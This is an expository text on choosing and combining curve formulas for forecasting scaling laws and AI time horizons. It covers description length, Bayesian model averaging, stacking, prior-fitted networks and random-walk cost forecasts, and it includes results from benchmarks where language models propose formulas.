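Analysts need some way to penalize complex formulas, and counting parameters is a crude one. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) lists competing formulas for loss when training data are limited. Two have seven parameters each, yet their R-squared values on test data are 0.94 and 0.73.

Bartlett and colleagues use description length, the amount of information needed to write down a formula, its parameter values and the data's deviations from it. The best formula has the shortest total:

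description length = k·ln n + cost of the parameter values − ln(highest likelihood).

Here k is the number of nodes and n is the number of different symbols in the formula. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. There are n^k ways to fill k nodes with n symbols, so k·ln n is the logarithm of the number of possible formulas of that size. Longer formulas get a larger penalty because there are more of them, and so more chances for one to fit by luck. A common approximation for the penalty for each parameter is half the logarithm of the number of observations, since more data justify recording the parameter to more digits.

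In the earlier example, the true loss was 1 + x^(−0.5), and an analyst with seven runs fitted a power law without a floor. Adding a floor takes the formula from five nodes and four symbols to seven nodes and five symbols, so the first term rises from 5·ln 4 = 6.9 to 7·ln 5 = 11.3 nats. The extra parameter adds another ½·ln 7 = 1.0, so the floor adds 5.3 nats in all.

The saving is half the drop in the sum of squared residuals, measured in units of the noise. With 1% noise, the floor reduces that sum from 149 to zero.

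| Noise | Runs | Saving from the floor | Cost of the floor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 75 nats | 5.3 nats | Add it |
| 5% | 7 | 3.0 nats | 5.3 nats | Leave it out |
| 5% | 70 (ten at each scale) | 30 nats | 6.5 nats | Add it |

With seven runs and 5% noise, the analyst would choose the formula without a floor, and the forecast at x = 1,000,000 would still be 68% too low. Like AIC, description length guards against overfitting but does not test the accuracy of forecasts far beyond the data.

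Bartlett and colleagues' results also show that a formula that describes the data economically may not be true. When they applied their method to data on how fast the universe has expanded, about 40 of 5.2 million formulas described the data more economically than the Friedmann equation, the standard formula from general relativity. This is weak evidence against the Friedmann equation, because the calculation leaves out the many other reasons physicists have to believe it. A forecaster with 40 such formulas and no theory would have little basis for choosing one.

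### Formulas proposed by language models

Language models can suggest formulas that a random search would take a long time to reach. *EvoDuet* (Jeong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model proposes formulas, a program scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones.

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on scaling laws with SLDBench, a benchmark of eight problems. Their agent revised both the formula and the way of fitting it. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's formulas extrapolated better than established ones devised by people.

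Meng and colleagues expanded the collection to 127 problems and selected 30 difficult ones. They gave eight AI systems results from small training runs and scored the systems' formulas on larger, unseen runs. In a second version, the systems were given only a price list of runs and had to choose which results to buy.

| Method | Median R-squared on hidden larger runs |
|---|---|
| One fixed power-law formula, all data | 0.455 |
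| AI systems, all data | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| AI systems, buying their data | 0.24 to 0.57 |

The comparison with the fixed formula favors the AI systems, because Meng and colleagues kept only problems on which that formula scored 0.8 or less. The medians also don't show how often the systems failed. Even with all the data, 11% of attempts either produced no usable score or did no better than predicting the average of the test results. When the systems bought their data, the figure was 32%.

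One failure came from an untested assumption about the curve. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of image models from 22 groups. It collected eight results from each of four groups that needed little compute and only two from each of 14 others, then assumed that one exponent applied to all the groups. Its R-squared was −10.8, and the 14 thinly sampled groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger runs from those groups could have shown whether the exponent was the same. The systems generally preferred runs that needed little compute, although runs that need more often do more to distinguish one formula from another.

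Results also varied between attempts. On 20% to 47% of the problems, depending on the system, R-squared was positive in some attempts and negative in others. An analyst could run a system many times and keep the best formula, but would then need a reliable way to recognise it.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are often poor at choosing the best of the formulas they try. The study tested 14 models on 118 scientific problems, using a scale on which the best published formula scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On average, the best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried in an attempt scored 0.14 higher than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Part of each gap is selection-induced bias, because the researchers used the held-out data to identify the best formula.

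Increasing the number of GPT-5.4-mini's attempts from 5 to 20 raised the best available score by 4.5 percentage points, but it raised the score of the formula the model chose by less than 2 points. A close fit did not guarantee a sensible formula either. On one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

### Rules for a wide search

An analyst who uses the test data to choose a formula cannot also use them to measure its accuracy. The analyst should therefore divide the data into three parts. For a scaling law, this means fitting the formulas to the smallest runs, choosing between them on somewhat larger runs, and testing the chosen formula once on the largest. After that test, the analyst can refit the formula to all the data before making the real forecast.

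If the winner fails and the analyst goes back to change the formula, the final test set becomes part of the search, and the next winner needs to be tested on new data. Automated searches can use up a test set quickly. A search with 100 rounds of eight candidates scores 800 formulas, which is enough to inflate the best score by about 3.2 standard errors if the scores are independent.

Researchers who share public data face the same problem collectively. The Meta team, for example, studied the public Farseer runs before choosing a formula, then tested it on a held-out part of the same set. Those results are weaker evidence than results on runs nobody had examined.

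Limits on a formula's shape can shorten the list of candidates without using any data. An analyst may require that loss never rises with more data, that it stays above zero, or that a score stays between 0% and 100%. In the opening example, requiring the growing quantity never to fall, or to stay above zero, would have excluded the polynomial that passed through all six points and then fell below zero. The shared spline for METR's success curves has such a limit, since it only allows difficulty to rise with task length.

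Such limits need a reason, because a wrong limit can exclude the correct formula. For example, a rule that loss never rises with model size would exclude double descent. Even correct limits can leave several formulas possible. An exponential and an S-curve both rise at every date, so requiring the curve to rise cannot determine whether a plateau is coming.

Finally, before looking at the test data, the analyst should register the candidate formulas, the fitting method, the measure of error and the rule for choosing a winner. Otherwise readers cannot tell how many alternatives the analyst tried and dropped, or correct for them. The number is easy to underestimate. Five curves, each fitted to hours and to log hours from three possible starting years, make 30 candidates. If their scores were independent, the bias would be 2.0 standard errors, compared with 1.2 for five candidates. An analyst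 can still add a formula later, but should label it as an addition and test it on new data.

A dozen time horizons are too few to divide into three useful parts. A forecaster can still register the formulas and their forecasts, then test them against the time horizons of new AI models.

### When a short list is better

A simple calculation supports Kwa and colleagues' choice of two-parameter curves for 12 frontier models. Suppose an analyst fits a curve to 12 evenly spaced points on a log scale and forecasts six steps beyond the last one. If the noise in each point has standard deviation σ, the forecast's standard error from this noise is 1.0σ for a straight line and 3.4σ for a parabola, which has one more parameter. If the noise is a factor of 1.6, roughly the scatter around METR's trend, the line's forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.6 and the parabola's by a factor of 5.

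The line is biased if the true trend bends. Its average squared error is smaller than the parabola's only if the true bend is less than one standard error of the estimated bend. This holds at any forecast distance, because the noise from estimating a bend and the bias from ignoring it grow at the same rate. With ten times as much data over the same range, the standard error is about a third as large, so a much smaller bend is worth including.

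This is mainly an argument for formulas with few parameters. Twenty two-parameter curves would avoid the parabola's noise, but with three or four held-out points an analyst could rarely tell which was best. Both arguments therefore support a short list of simple curves when points are few and noisy, no more are available, and nothing else is known about the shape.

They are weaker for training loss. A developer can do more small training runs, and has good reason to expect a floor because no model can predict every next word of a text. Leaving out the floor because seven noisy runs fail to show it would ignore that knowledge. If the data cannot determine the floor, the developer can restrict it to a plausible range instead of setting it to zero.

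The case for simple curves also concerns only the forecast itself and does not justify narrow error bars. The line's standard error of 1.0σ assumes that the trend has no bend. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2017) studies forecasters who see the same data but consider different numbers of variables. With few observations, the most confident forecaster typically uses fewer variables than actually matter. In one example, two forecasters have five observations of an outcome that depends on 100 variables. The one who considers a single variable soon feels sure of its effect, while the one who considers all 100 remains uncertain after so few observations. The first may win an auction or a boardroom argument despite having the wrong model.

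## Forecasting with several curves at once

When several curves fit about equally well, a forecaster can keep them all and give each a weight, though choosing the weights is difficult. Combining the weighted curves gives a probability for each outcome that reflects the forecaster's doubt about which curve family is right.

### Two ways to set the weights

Bayesian model averaging weights each family by its probability given the data. If the families are M₁ to M_K, the data are y and the unknown quantity is Δ, the forecast is

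p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y)·p(Mₖ | y), with p(Mₖ | y) proportional to p(Mₖ)·p(y | Mₖ).

Here p(Mₖ) is the family's prior probability. The last factor, p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ)·p(θ | Mₖ) dθ, is the likelihood averaged over the prior on the parameters θ, as in a Bayes factor.

Bayesian model averaging is the right calculation if the true family is on the list and the priors are sound. If the true family is missing, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) notes that the weight ends up on the single family nearest the truth as data accumulate. The weights also depend heavily on the priors for the parameters. If a parameter's prior is already much wider than the data require, making it ten times wider hardly changes the fitted curve but reduces the family's weight relative to the others about tenfold.

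Stacking chooses the weights that would have predicted held-out observations best. It maximizes

(1/n)·Σᵢ log[Σₖ wₖ·p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)], with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1,

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation i. The analyst fits each family without one observation, records the probability it gave to that observation, and repeats this for all n. For a trend over time, it is better to fit only the observations that came before yᵢ.

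Yao and colleagues compare the methods on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidates are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. If the average of n observations is exactly 3.4, Bayesian averaging favours the curve at 3 over the curve at 4 by odds of e^(0.1n), which is 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations and almost 500 million to 1 after 200. The stacking weights settle at roughly 62% for the curve at 3 and 38% for the curve at 4. The resulting mixture has a divergence from the truth of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the curve at 3 alone.

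Listing near-copies of a curve also distorts Bayesian averaging. In the same example with 15 observations, the curve at 4 has a weight of 18%. Listing it twice raises its total weight to 31% with the same data. The duplicate would not change stacking's forecast. An analyst who lists one exponential and three slightly different accelerating curves, all with equal priors, gives acceleration a 75% chance before looking at the data.

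Yao and colleagues found that stacking was unstable in very small samples, and that leave-one-out scores estimated accuracy on new data poorly when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule, a three-parameter S-curve needs at least 15 points, which is about the number of frontier models that the published fits to METR's horizons have used.

They would rather avoid weights by building one larger model that includes the separate families as special cases. For example, the exponential and the accelerating curve differ only in d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, so a forecaster can put a probability distribution over d instead of choosing between d = 1 and d = 0.9.

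### A threshold that one curve never reaches

Suppose a time horizon was 16 hours at the end of March 2026, and three curves fit the measurements up to then about equally well. The exponential doubles every four months. On the accelerating curve, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve starts at the same rate as the exponential but levels off at 1,000 hours. The forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work.

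The table assumes that each predicted waiting time has a normal error with a standard deviation of 20%.

| Curve | Median date | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | December 2027 | 52% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Exponential | July 2028 | 11% | 82% | 99.9% |
| S-curve | Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three, equal weights | August 2028 | 21% | 61% | 67% |

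The combined probability for each year is the weighted average of the three above it. It never rises above 67%, because the S-curve has a third of the weight. A forecaster who used only the exponential would have given 99.9% by the end of 2029.

The combined forecast has no mean date because "never" can't be averaged with dates. Leaving out the S-curve gives a mean in April 2028, but this is the mean date only if the horizon eventually reaches 2,000 hours. The median still exists because more than half the probability falls on actual dates.

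Averaging the curves themselves is no better. After 36 months, the S-curve gives about 890 hours, the exponential 8,200 and the accelerating curve 61 million. Their average, about 20 million hours, mostly reflects the accelerating curve.

### Weights beyond the data

Weights based on the observed range may not hold outside it. In this example, the three curves predict horizons of 44, 45 and 47 hours after six months, and 115, 128 and 167 hours after a year. METR's usual error is about a factor of two, so even a measurement exactly on the accelerating curve after a year would raise that curve's weight only from 33% to 43%.

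Stacking has the same difficulty. If all the curves give nearly the same probability to every held-out point, almost any set of weights scores equally well. This is harmless within the range of the data, where the curves agree, but beyond it the choice of weights can put the chance of ever reaching 2,000 hours anywhere from 0% to 100%. Forecasters face a similar problem with Moss's four trajectories for METR's data, whose held-out scores were nearly tied.

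The forecaster therefore has to judge which mechanisms are plausible, for example whether AI will speed up its own development or whether gains from reasoning will run out. One way to make this judgment explicit is to assign a probability to each mechanism and then divide it among that mechanism's curves, so that similar curves don't get more weight just because there are many of them. The forecaster should also publish each curve's forecast separately and explain its weight, so that readers can use their own weights instead.

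The next table varies the weight on the S-curve and splits the rest equally between the other two.

| Weight on the S-curve | By end of 2028 | Ever | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% | April 2028 |
| 33% | 61% | 67% | August 2028 |
| 60% | 36% | 40% | None |

Readers who disagree about a plateau can see that their disagreement changes the forecast for 2028 by 46 percentage points, far more than a year of new measurements is likely to change it.

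### Probability for curves not on the list

No weighting can make up for a missing family if all the listed curves err in the same direction. In the earlier example of a loss with a floor, the two listed families forecast 0.32 and −0.78 at x = 1,000,000, while the true loss was 1.001. Any weighted average of the two forecasts lies between them and is therefore too low. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, similarly notes that a weighted sum of distributions cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way. The bell curve at 3.4 is an example. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect a long enough list of candidates to come close.

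A forecaster can reserve a probability r for "none of these". To avoid Gelman and Shalizi's objection to updating such a probability, the forecaster can keep r fixed and report a range. If the listed curves give an event probability P, the overall probability lies between

(1 − r)·P and (1 − r)·P + r.

The lower end assumes the event never happens if the true curve is not on the list, and the upper end assumes it always does. With r = 20% and equal weights, the chance of reaching 2,000 hours by the end of 2028 is between 49% and 69%.

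Past forecasts can help estimate r. Suppose 90% intervals from the listed curves contained only 75% of actual outcomes. If the intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time when the true curve is on the list, r must be at least (0.90 − 0.75)/0.90, or about 17%. It must be higher if outcomes from unlisted curves sometimes fall inside the intervals too. AI trends offer few independent past forecasts, so a forecaster may have to use a failure rate from other technologies and say so.

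### Mixtures of learning curves

A learning curve shows a neural network's accuracy as training proceeds, and a good forecast of where it will end lets a developer stop poor runs early. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter describe a preliminary study of such forecasts in *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). They first tried Bayesian model averaging on ten curve families, but found that it often became overconfident in a single imperfect curve.

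They then added the curves together. In the full version, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, used eleven families in one formula,

f(t) = Σₖ wₖ·fₖ(t | θₖ),

and estimated all the weights and parameters jointly. Unlike stacking, which mixes separate forecasts, this produces a single curve that can have a shape none of the families has. The prior required positive weights and a final accuracy above the starting one. The program stopped a run if it had less than a 5% chance of beating the best network so far. This made the search for good settings about twice as fast. On one image task, the average search took 18 hours instead of 40.

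The mixture was useful for stopping runs, but its intervals were poor. In the 2014 study, 11% of final accuracies fell above the 90% interval, 30% inside it and 59% below it. (The paper prints these as 0.11%, 0.30% and 0.59%, but they add up to 1, so they must be fractions.) Domhan and colleagues attributed this to their prior, which did not fully capture how learning curves flatten. They accepted the error because overestimating a run only wastes some computing, while underestimating it could discard the best network. A forecaster who needed accurate intervals would have had to reserve at least 67% of the probability for curves outside the mixture.

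### A network trained on simulated curves

A neural network can also learn to weigh many possible curves. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* trains a transformer on 1.6 million simulated scaling curves. The network takes the first part of each curve as input and predicts a probability distribution for the rest. With enough training, its forecast approximates an average over all the simulated curves, weighted by how well they match the observed points.

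The simulated curves are therefore the prior. They come in three shapes:

- a single falling curve, either M4, which can start flat, or the version of M3 that levels off
- two to four falling segments, joined at random places
- a fall, a rise and another fall, as in double descent

Each curve also has random noise. The researchers adjusted the simulation by hand until the curves resembled real ones from several fields.

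They tested the network on real scaling curves. The errors below are again on a log scale. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and how often outcomes fell within the predicted range.

| Test curves | Network's error | Best single formula's error | Network's calibration error | Best other method's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image tasks | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
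| 44 language curves | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| 192 language-model training curves | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.150 |

The network had the lowest average error in all four groups and the best calibration in three. Even so, its stated confidence was typically off by 23 to 34 percentage points, based on the square roots of its calibration scores.

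Its wide range of shapes also made some forecasts worse. Including curves that rise reduced the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033, but increased it on the language curves from 0.015 to 0.019. The researchers think the language curves are too simple to benefit from the added shapes. On machine translation, a Bayesian fit of M4 alone had an error of 0.014, compared with 0.025 for the network.

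The main limit on forecasting comes from how the researchers split the simulated curves into visible and hidden parts. If the visible part ends in a rise, the network learns to predict a later fall. If it ends in a falling segment, the hidden part never contains another break, because the researchers considered such breaks too hard to predict and thought that allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain. The network's intervals therefore don't allow for a change in the form of a falling curve. Given only the first fall of a double-descent curve, the network missed the rise that followed.

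### Letting random shocks accumulate

A forecaster can also keep one simple trend but let growth vary at random from year to year. Farmer and Lafond do this for technology costs. Let y be the logarithm of cost. The usual trend line assumes y_t = y₀ + μt + noise, so a surprise this year has no effect on next year's cost. Their model is

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

where μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently moves the level from which later changes start.

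The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated average change. Its error has two parts, τ(μ − μ̂) from misjudging the average change, and the sum of τ future shocks. If the analyst estimates μ and K from m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)]·(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks and remains no matter how much past data the analyst has. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the average change. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate K.

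The next table compares the typical error with that of a trend line fitted to the same 17 yearly values (m = 16). Each column is scaled so that the error one year ahead is 1.

| Years ahead | Trend line | Accumulating shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The actual errors were even larger. In their 6,391 hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that shocks in neighbouring years were positively correlated, which nearly doubles the expected squared error of forecasts many years ahead. They chose the strength of that correlation, 0.63 on their scale, to match the errors. Estimates from the individual cost series averaged only 0.25, and Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is well specified.

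Their solar forecast shows how wide intervals can be when they reflect the actual uncertainty. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15. For 2030, the model gives a median of about $0.15, a 95% interval from $0.02 to $1.13, and about a 5% chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 cost series because those series showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, so the tests favour technologies that kept improving. The model also assumes that the average growth rate, μ, never changes. If μ took random steps, the squared error would eventually grow as τ³, since each step affects every later year. The model treats measurement error as a real shock and starts the forecast from the latest value, so an error in METR's latest horizon would shift the whole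 forecast.

### How these compare with one fitted curve

The alternatives widen the usual confidence interval around a fitted curve in different ways.

| Method | What it reports | Main doubt it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted curve | A central path and an interval for the curve | Whether the family is right |
| Guaranteed range (Mlodozeniec and Frei) | The highest and lowest forecasts among near-optimal fits | Other families |
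| Bayesian model averaging | A mixture that usually narrows to one family as data grow | Unlisted families |
| Stacking | The mixture that best predicted held-out data | Whether its weights hold beyond the data |
| Network trained on simulated curves | A distribution at each scale | Shapes missing from the simulation, including later breaks |
| Accumulating shocks | A central path with an interval that widens quickly | A lasting change in average growth |

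A forecaster can combine some of these, for example by letting shocks accumulate around each curve and then weighting the curves. In the 2,000-hour example, this would widen the range of dates under the exponential and the accelerating curve, but the chance that the horizon never reaches 2,000 hours would still depend mainly on the weight given to the S-curve.
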